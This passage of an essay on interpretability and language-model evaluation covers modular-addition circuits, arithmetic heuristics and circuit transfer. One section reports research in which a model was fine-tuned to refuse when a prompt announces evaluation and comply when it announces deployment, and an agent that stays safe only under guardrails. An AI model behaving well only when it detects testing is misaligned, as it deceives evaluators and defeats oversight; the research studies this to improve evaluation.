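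Simplicity is the most doubtful virtue on the list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer three measures of it (the number of entities, the length of the description and the length of the shortest program that generates it), which can rank explanations differently. If a network uses many special-case rules to produce its answers, the simplest explanation of those answers will be false. Virtues can help researchers decide which hypothesis to test next, but only interventions can show whether that hypothesis is correct.

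### What the internals leave out

Even a perfect account of a network's internals would be constitutive, showing how the network favours the first option but not why training gave it that tendency. For the worm, the corresponding question is about evolution and development, not physiology. Perhaps the first option was right unusually often in the training texts. We can't tell from the final weights, since different training histories could in principle produce the same ones. To test this explanation, a researcher could train a second model on texts in which the right answers are evenly spread across positions and see whether the tendency disappears.

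Behaviour also depends on the larger system that turns a language model's token probabilities into actions. Suppose the probabilities for the letters A to D are 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and A is right. A system that always takes the most probable letter is right every time, while one that samples from the probabilities is right 40 per cent of the time. Prompts, tools and other models can make larger differences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that model-level explanations may not suffice for systems that call a model repeatedly or combine several models. They compare groups of AI agents to markets, which are hard to understand by analysing a single trader.

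A model's score also depends on the marking rule and the answer key. Wong and colleagues note that the letter with the highest probability often disagrees with the answer that the same model gives when it writes at length, so the score depends on which of these the examiner counts. To see the effect of the answer key, suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions whatever the order of the options, and outputs "A" for the other 40. If A is the right answer to ten of those 40, the model scores 70. If the examiner moves the right answers to those questions away from A, it scores 60, and if the examiner moves them all to A, it scores 100. Shuffling the options at random leaves the expected score at 70, but giving credit only for questions that the model gets right in every order reduces it to 60. The model's mechanism is the same in each case, so these differences come entirely from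 the answer key and the marking rule.

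## Can a test result show which mechanism produced it?

A test result rarely identifies a single mechanism. Two networks may give the same answers on a test but differ on other inputs, so a longer test might distinguish them. They may also agree on every possible input but compute their answers differently, in which case no test of their answers can distinguish them. The best-understood example of the second case comes from small transformers that add numbers modulo p.

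### Adding by rotation

Addition modulo p gives the remainder when the sum is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network quickly memorised the training pairs but failed on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

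Success on the unseen pairs rules out a table of memorised answers as the mechanism, because even a table that used the fact that a + b = b + a would cover only about 30 per cent of those pairs. But success doesn't show which general method the network uses.

The team found the method by examining the weights and activations. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. The attention and MLP stages then add the two angles using school trigonometry:

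cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc,

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a single circle, a candidate right beside the correct one would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore adds up the results for five frequencies. All five waves peak at the right answer, and they largely cancel elsewhere.

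A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. The network's error rose sharply when Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the logits, and fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those five.

### Adding by averaging

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock algorithm and found that some networks use a different one. The clock algorithm has to multiply cos wa by cos wb, which attention makes possible because its input-dependent weights multiply the values. Zhong and colleagues trained two networks with p = 59, one with standard attention and one with every attention weight fixed at the same constant. The network with constant attention can only add the two numbers' vectors before the MLP, but it still learned the task perfectly.

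It works from the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The network still has to double the angle, which it can do without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and neurons that set negative numbers to zero can easily build absolute values. The two algorithms give these logits on each circle:

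clock: cos w(a+b−c)

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both come to 1. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 6 and 7, which are neighbours, but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, which are nearly opposite. For 1 and 7, which are exactly opposite, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the logit is zero for every candidate answer. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p = 59, but some come close, so the network uses several circles, and numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually farther from opposite on another.

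Zhong and colleagues measured these differences. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit would respond to a small change in the first number's vector and to the same change in the second's. The pizza algorithm adds the vectors immediately, so the responses should be identical. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, averaged over all distances and divided by the spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the logit depends mainly on distance. The team also removed most of the information in the number vectors, leaving only one or three circles.

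| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle left, the constant-attention network was right 32.8 per cent of the time and always failed at certain distances between a and b, as the extra factor implies. The pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

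An evaluator who recorded only answers would have seen 3,481 correct ones from each network. Distance irrelevance, however, can be computed from the logits alone, without looking inside the network, so a more detailed record of the outputs shows part of what accuracy misses. The team's mechanistic account also includes a behavioural test. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP's outputs for all possible inputs to confirm that it doubles the angle, which doesn't show how its neurons do so.

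Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. As the team increased the role of attention, networks switched from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at a higher level of attention. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles.

### Two algorithms or one?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, the "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem". The exact theorem applies to moduli that split into factors with no common divisor other than 1. For example, 15 is 3 × 5, so the remainders on division by 3 and by 5 determine any number from 0 to 14. If those remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8, because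 only 8 is in both of the lists 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 3, 8, 13.

A prime such as 59 has no such factors. But a neuron with a given frequency responds to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and those numbers can serve as an approximate list. The right answer is the number that appears on every list. For 59 numbers, the team's theorem implies that five random frequencies are enough to give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer's logit will exceed every other logit by more than a tenth of the right answer's logit.

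McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on networks with one to four layers and many training settings. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron's input with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy. For transformers, they needed another kind of wave after the first layer. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all the designs more often learned frequencies that yield exact lists.

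This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' findings, because two networks can follow the same plan but carry out its steps differently. Similarly, two programs can search a maze in the same order but store their lists of unexplored paths in different ways.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock algorithm does not arise naturally at all. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two trained networks, grouped the neurons by frequency, and plotted the numbers entering one group for every pair of inputs. The points should form a circle if attention had already added the angles, or fill a disc if it had only averaged the vectors. Both networks produced a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks followed a similar pattern.

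This is good evidence against the original account of what attention does in the clock network, but weaker evidence that the two networks compute the same way throughout, because it concerns only what enters the neurons. In the team's own comparison, gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between the two designs, although neither it nor distance irrelevance could classify every network. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured a real difference, even if it is wrong to describe it as "two algorithms".

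The older names are still in use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard network as using the clock algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the unifying account but presents the clock and the pizza as alternatives. *The Discrete-Log Clock* also shows that another apparent difference, between networks that multiply modulo p and networks that add, came from how researchers had labelled the inputs. Networks that multiply had seemed to use every frequency, while networks that add use only a few. The difference disappears when each number is written as a power of a fixed number g, because multiplying the numbers then means adding their exponents.

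Researchers in this case had access to every weight and every possible input, yet they still disagree about whether there is one mechanism or two. They disagree partly about how much detail a description of a mechanism should include, and more data won't settle that part.

### Right and wrong for the wrong reasons

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *performance* and *competence*. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student who doesn't know the material does well on an exam by cheating, or one who knows it panics and does badly.

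Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers usually apply the distinction to a model's successes, asking whether they are genuine, but take its failures at face value. They call the causes of misleading failures auxiliary factors and describe three kinds.

A test can require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering the question also requires the ability to make judgements about sentences. Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between people and models. In one study, people outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the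 people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model can also fail because it has too little computation. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps per token, and some problems need more steps than it can perform if it has to answer immediately. A model that fails such a problem may solve it when it writes out intermediate steps. One experimental model repeats its internal computation before each word, and changing only the number of repetitions can change whether it picks the right word to complete a sentence.

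Finally, another process in the network can interfere with the competent one. The clearest case is Nanda and colleagues' network, which built the rotation circuit between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data while its test error barely moved. When the team deleted all but the key frequencies from the logits, they could see the progress, because the error began falling much earlier. Test performance improved only when training also removed the memorised answers. A behavioural test at 9,000 passes would have found no sign of an ability that the network had largely acquired.

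Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a strategy because people don't use it. Competence at addition depends on whether the method is general, and a strange algorithm might be general in a way that a huge table of memorised sums is not. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a possible example in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This is an unusual way to count months, but it gives some reason to expect correct answers to new questions, as long as the model keeps using the mechanism.

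Researchers could explain away any failure by blaming auxiliary factors. Language models do well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but worse when the puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary if the failure is caused by parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. Applying this criterion usually requires looking inside the model. Without doing so, researchers can still make counting easier and check whether the errors disappear. If they don't, Webb and colleagues' explanation becomes less plausible.

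### Weighing a success against a failure

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a 2026 proposal, puts these judgements into a common form. An evaluator starts with probabilities for several hypotheses about the strategy a model uses, estimates how likely each strategy is to produce the observed result, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(strategy | result) = P(result | strategy) × P(strategy) / P(result).

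Suppose a model has either a general algorithm or a shortcut, and the evaluator considers them equally likely. On a new kind of item, the general algorithm would succeed with probability 0.9 and the shortcut with probability 0.2. If the model succeeds, the probability of the general algorithm rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If it fails, the probability falls to 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11.

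Now suppose there is an even chance that the item's format disrupts the model's processing, which would reduce the general algorithm's probability of success to 0.2. The algorithm's overall probability of success is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. This averaging over an unknown factor is called marginalisation. A failure now reduces the probability of the general algorithm only to 0.225 / 0.625 = 0.36, because the format might have caused the failure.

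Asking more questions in the same format hardly helps, because a confusing format would be confusing every time. Ten failures in a row therefore lower the probability only to about 0.33. An evaluator who treated them as independent would wrongly calculate 0.003. A single failure in a format known not to be confusing would be more informative than all ten.

According to the proposal, behavioural evidence deserves more weight for people than for language models. Psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology suggest which strategies a person might plausibly use, and psychologists know a lot about how attention, motivation and memory affect test results. Evaluators of language models have only weak grounds for judging in advance which strategies a model is likely to use, and they know much less about how prompt format, the way the model splits text into tokens, and training data affect its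 results. On this view, mechanistic evidence can distinguish between strategies where behavioural evidence can't.

How much a mechanistic experiment helps also depends on how likely its result is under each explanation. The evaluator now gives the general algorithm a probability of 0.36. If a patching experiment produces a result that has probability 0.8 under the general algorithm and 0.1 under the shortcut, that probability rises to 0.82. But if backup components or a poor choice of replacement activations make the result almost as likely under the shortcut, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, it rises only to 0.41. The result of an intervention can depend on factors other than the mechanism being tested, and the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms shows that researchers can disagree about how to interpret even complete data on a network's internals. Mechanistic evidence is stronger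 than behavioural evidence when researchers understand the intervention better than the test, not simply because it comes from inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues find that mechanistic evidence is mostly absent for language models that act as agents.

### Policies that agree on every test

The general algorithm and the shortcut give different probabilities of success, so enough varied tests would distinguish them. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers hypotheses that no result of a given test could tell apart. He asks whether good behaviour in a safety test can establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it would also follow the intended rules elsewhere.

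An interaction history h is a sequence of inputs to the model and its actions in response. A test E can produce only a finite set of histories, H_E. A hypothesis θ about the model determines a policy π(a | h, z), the probability of each action a given the history h and a signal z. The signal is anything available to the model that correlates with being tested, such as the wording of a prompt. Santos-Grueiro calls θ verifiable under E if no other hypothesis would give the same probabilities for everything the evaluator might observe. The theorem makes three assumptions:

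1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
2. The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on z.
3. There are two different hypotheses whose policies agree on H_E and differ elsewhere.

It concludes that the test can't distinguish those two hypotheses and so can't identify either. At best, the test identifies a class of policies that all pass it.

The proof starts with the probability of a history, which is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's actions, averaged over the values of z that occur in the test. The inputs and the signal follow the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption, so do the actions. Each history therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and so does any score calculated from the histories.

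The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion, and the proof doesn't use the second. The theorem would apply to a model that gets one untested sum wrong and is otherwise identical to a perfect one, even if the model had no sensitivity to being tested. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. In Bayesian terms, the result is that a test leaves the odds between two hypotheses unchanged if they predict the same results. An evaluator who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the policy being safe everywhere, rather than only in tests, will still be at 99 to 1 after the model passes. How worrying that is depends on how often training produces policies that are safe only in tests, which the theorem doesn't address.

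A second, more informative result limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. If everything the model sees carries I nats of information about which setting it is in, the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). For example, if the model's only cue points to the right setting 60 per cent of the time, it carries about 0.02 nats, so no action can be more than about 20 percentage points more likely in one setting than in the other. Making tests resemble real use therefore lowers this limit. But the tasks are part of what the model sees, so a test made up of unusual questions reveals information about the setting even if nothing labels it as a test.

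Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. The agent is programmed to take the safe path where there are many guardrails and a risky shortcut where there are few. In 100,000 runs with guardrails always present, it failed 0.008 per cent of the time, about as rarely as an agent programmed to be safe everywhere. When guardrails were present only half the time, it failed in 48 per cent of runs, while the safe agent failed in 0.024 per cent.

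In the demonstration with a language model, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on user prompts that were each paired with two system prompts, one announcing an evaluation and one announcing deployment. The model learned to output the label "refuse" after the first and "comply" after the second. On new user prompts with the same two system prompts, it produced the intended label every time. An evaluator who used only the evaluation prompt would have seen it output "refuse" every time.

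The behaviour depended heavily on exact wording, apparently because the model had learned to react to two particular texts rather than to the idea of being tested. When Santos-Grueiro rephrased the system prompts without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases. Most of this drop came from losing the required format, since two thirds of the outputs contained neither label. In the 960 cases where the model did give a label, it gave "refuse" 959 times, whichever setting the prompt described.

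The demonstration shows that fine-tuning can easily install a policy that one fixed test won't reveal. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such policies, or that they would survive a more varied test, and Santos-Grueiro claims neither. Finding out whether deployed models recognise tests and change their behaviour requires separate empirical evidence.

### What behaviour can rule out

A behavioural test can still count against a mechanism. If a mechanism predicts a result that doesn't occur, either the model lacks that mechanism or some auxiliary assumption is false. The challenge is to find a result that would be unlikely under rival mechanisms.

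Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested an economic theory of how people choose between products. According to the theory, a shopper values a product at

α_Q × quality − α_P × price,

and the setting changes the weights α_Q and α_P. In a farm shop, jam seems like a treat, so the shopper gives more weight to quality and less to price. In a convenience store the reverse happens. People therefore buy more of the expensive jam in the farm shop.

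The researchers gave 12 language models such choices in a dataset of 140,000 trials. Every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase, on average more than twice as often. This result alone would be a strong match with people, but a model could produce the same shift without changing either weight, for instance by adding a fixed bonus to the premium product whenever the prompt mentions a treat.

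The team varied the price and quality of the premium product in small steps and measured how strongly the choices responded, to separate these possibilities. A fixed bonus would make the premium product more attractive at every price but leave the response to a price rise unchanged. The theory predicts a weaker response to price and a stronger response to quality. Across ten models and five kinds of prompt, only 26 per cent of the combinations showed both changes. Another 12 per cent showed the opposite of both, and the rest showed only one of the predicted changes.

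This is good evidence that most of these models don't reweight price and quality as the theory says people do. It isn't conclusive, because another language model scored each product's quality, and the tested models may have judged quality differently. It also doesn't refute the theory's other step, in which the shopper first classifies the purchase as a treat or a necessity. The prompts had their largest effects on purchases that could be classified either way, as that step predicts.

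Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach more generally in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. They warn that a model can match human data well on average and still fail in the conditions that psychologists designed to separate two theories. They would give those conditions the most weight and compare several models, including versions with a component removed, to find out what a behaviour requires. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) supports comparing models by showing that language models whose word predictions correlate about equally well with people's can still differ substantially from people and from one another.

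Contrasts of this kind can only distinguish between mechanisms that somebody has already thought of. Anyone with access to a modular addition network's logits could have checked whether they depended on the distance between a and b. But there was little reason to check before Zhong and colleagues described the pizza algorithm, and a network that passed every test would have looked like further support for the clock algorithm.

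## Does one measured behaviour come from one mechanism?

Evaluators usually score a language model on items that people would call one task, such as addition. Two networks can use different algorithms for the same task, and a single network could also use several, depending on the numbers or the wording of the prompt. Any explanation of the score that assumes one algorithm would then be wrong for some of the items.

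### A faithful circuit for two unrelated tasks

The usual way of finding a circuit can't reveal this. For every edge e in the network's graph and every prompt x, researchers estimate a score s(e; x) for how much the model's answer depends on that edge. They then average over all n prompts,

s(e) = (1/n) × [s(e; x₁) + … + s(e; xₙ)],

and keep the edges with the highest averages. This procedure returns one circuit however many mechanisms the prompts involve.

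Rai and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using prompts from two clearly different tasks. One was addition, as in "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, which requires keeping track of which object is where. For example, a prompt might put some medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and end with "Box D contains the". The researchers used 600 addition prompts, 600 entity-binding prompts, or 300 of each. Each circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's edges.

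| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for them. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone, so its faithfulness does not reveal that it covers two mechanisms. Its edges, however, show that it is mostly a combination of the other two circuits. It shares 55 per cent of them only with the entity-binding circuit, 15 per cent only with the addition circuit, 28 per cent with both and 2 per cent with neither.

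A circuit found using a mixture of prompts from two tasks can be fairly faithful on a task that supplied only a minority of them. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for completing repeated sequences of names scored −0.47 on indirect object identification. When 30 per cent of the prompts came from indirect object identification, the resulting circuit was 88 per cent as faithful on that task as a dedicated circuit.

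Mixing doesn't always have this effect. With a cruder method of estimating the edge scores, the circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so testing it on both tasks would have exposed the problem.

### When circuits transfer between variants of a task

Even an ordinary dataset for one task might mix examples that a model handles with different mechanisms. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For indirect object identification, they added a third person, used the passive voice or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For entity binding, they varied the number of boxes and which box the question was about. They compared pairs of variants that differed in one respect, making 136 comparisons across three models.

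Let f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) be the faithfulness of the circuit from variant i on test prompts from variant j. The shortfall from using the wrong variant's circuit is

Δ = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ).

Some shortfalls will be due to chance, because each test set has only 200 prompts. To estimate how large these chance shortfalls could be, the team drew two random samples from a variant's test set, allowing repeats, and recorded how much the faithfulness of that variant's own circuit differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the variant's noise threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer counted as a failure only if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' thresholds. The median threshold was 0.056.

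| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task. In sequence completion, every circuit transferred.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit transfers in only one direction between questions about the first of eight boxes and questions about the last. The first-box circuit scores only 0.27 on last-box questions, where the dedicated circuit scores 0.93. The last-box circuit scores 1.22 on first-box questions, where the dedicated circuit scores 0.80. This counts as a successful transfer, although a score above 1 also means the circuit doesn't match the full model. Rai and colleagues offer two interpretations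 of a one-way transfer: the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or the two may be distinct but overlap.

A one-way transfer can also occur because one of the circuits is poor. Qwen's circuit for lists of three boxes scores only 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the circuit for lists of eight scores 1.55 on the same prompts. Such a result gives little evidence about whether one mechanism includes the other.

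The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms. They include the change from names to "Person X" and "Person Y", which failed in all three models. But the noise threshold covers only the choice of test prompts, and the circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. Two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts shared only 58 per cent of each circuit's edges. The figure was 30 to 48 per cent for the seven pairs, and would be 2.6 per cent for random sets of edges. The circuits for these pairs therefore differ more than repeated searches would explain, but still share many edges.

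### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by how the network processes them before looking for circuits. They list the edges that matter most for each prompt, compress each list to 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar lists. They then find a separate circuit for each group. They do not give the clustering algorithm the task or variant each prompt came from.

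The algorithm separated distinct tasks well. For GPT-2 small, it split a mixture of indirect object identification and sequence completion prompts into seven groups, and no group contained prompts from both tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of those pairs, circuits from different groups clearly covered different variants, while random groups produced a boundary between variants in only two. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

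For variants of one task, Rai and colleagues also fixed the number of groups in advance, because the automatic method made too many. A researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know the right number. The team therefore treats the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which still need testing.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

A model may use different parts of its network for different numbers, even when the wording of the prompt stays the same. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main model was Llama-3-8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They used patching to find a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP blocks in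 the second half of the network produce the answer.

The team then patched individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. They recorded these neurons' activations for every pair of numbers. One neuron responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and its output weights raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to a number's remainder after division, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers.

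An automatic procedure compared the prompts that most activated a neuron with the prompts that each simple rule would select. It assigned a rule to the neuron if the overlap exceeded 60 per cent. It found at least one rule for 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

Several rules can together determine an answer that none of them determines alone. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 140 to 165, and a third favours answers ending in 8. If each rule adds 1 to the logits of the numbers it favours, the logit of 158 rises by 3 and every other number's logit rises by at most 2.

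Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by removing neurons. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. They say accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons respond to only some of the prompts that fit their rule, and because other rules still contribute to the right answer. They then removed neurons chosen separately for each prompt, from several rules that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply, so which neurons matter depends on the numbers in the prompt.

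The rules also help explain errors. The prompts that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The model had relevant rules for the prompts it got wrong, but those rules were too weak.

This "bag of heuristics" can be counted as one mechanism or many, depending on the level of description. At the level of neurons there are many, and about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation. At a more abstract level there is one procedure, which adds up the support from every rule that applies. McCracken and colleagues give a similar account of modular addition, in which the right answer is the number that appears on every list, and they call it an algorithm. Unlike a fully general method, the heuristics can be weak for particular numbers, so success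 on one sum is limited evidence of success on the next.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories of rule, and that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, reach a compatible conclusion about multiplication. They find that models first learn shortcuts that need few input tokens and later add more complex ones, without learning the multiplication algorithm. One rival explanation of arithmetic in language models is based on trigonometry.

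### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Llama-3-8B correctly answered 75 per cent of 2,520 multiplications written in symbols, 97 per cent of those written as Python code and 65 per cent of those written as word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) examines whether the model uses different neurons for each format or uses the same neurons less effectively in some formats.

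The researchers identified the important neurons separately for each of the three formats, using only prompts that the model answered correctly, and kept the neurons that appeared in all three sets. The sets overlapped most when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Disabling the shared neurons sharply reduced faithfulness, whereas disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

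Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. During the failed attempt, they replaced the shared neurons' activations at the last position with those from the successful attempt. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Doing the same with random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

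The experiment shows that the later parts of the network can use these neurons' signals in any format, but not why the signals were wrong in the failed attempt. The replacement activations came from a run that produced the right answer, so the patch may simply have supplied that answer. The original fault could lie in earlier layers or in the attention heads that deliver the numbers, and those parts might well differ between formats.

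Most of the shared neurons don't do exactly the same job in all three formats either. Using the same rule categories as Nikankin and colleagues, the researchers found that only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons had identical labels in every format. Most of the others had some labels in common.

### Instructions, examples and shared attention heads

People can ask a model for a translation or an antonym with an instruction, such as "The antonym of push is", or with examples, such as "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; push:". Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same antonym questions can differ by a factor of four depending on the prompt.

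Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, trace part of this variation to attention heads that the two prompting styles share. They tested 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, including translation, plurals, antonyms and capital cities. They also tried three two-step tasks and one code-writing task.

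Yang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the model's final matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For "The capital city of Japan is", one head's highest-scoring tokens included "cities" and "towns". They call a head a lexical task head if, for at least 10 per cent of the prompts in a given style, its top ten tokens include at least one from a list of words describing the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two prompt styles shared 73 per cent of these heads on average.

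To test whether the heads affect behaviour, the researchers gave the model a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. They then replaced the heads' outputs with their scaled average outputs on prompts that asked for capitals. This recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of task performance, depending on the task, and it worked with outputs from either prompting style. Outputs from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not have the same effect.

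Prompts that the model answered correctly also activated more of the heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts it got wrong. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active heads as the prompt included more examples. Strengthening the heads on failed prompts corrected some of the model's answers and caused more of the later answer-retrieving heads to produce the right answer.

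Some failures involved a competing task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the producer, "Dodge". North Korea, in the second example, could be either the product's producer or its country. Prompts like this weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened the heads for the competing task.

The range of 10 to 90 per cent measures how much performance the shared heads can restore to a bare prompt, not how much of the difference between ordinary prompts they explain. Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as partial. Other work has found that function vectors, a different kind of task representation, come from mostly separate heads for instructions and for examples. Yang and colleagues' method also finds only heads whose outputs translate into suitable words, so it could miss unshared heads that encode the task in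 some other way.

These findings are compatible with Rai and colleagues' failed transfers. Yang and colleagues compared a selected type of head, while Rai and colleagues compared whole circuits, which can differ even if they share important parts. If a mechanism consists of parts and their organisation, a model can use many of the same parts for two prompts without using the same mechanism.

### Answers with the same meaning

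A model can also give many different answers to a single prompt. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions and compared them in two ways. A separate model converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning. To represent the computation behind the answer, the team used transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that approximate an MLP block with a small number of active features. They multiplied each feature's activation hⱼ on the question by the rate at which the logit ℓₜ of the answer's t-th token changes with it, and averaged over the answer's T tokens:

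aⱼ = (1/T) × Σₜ hⱼ × (∂ℓₜ/∂hⱼ).

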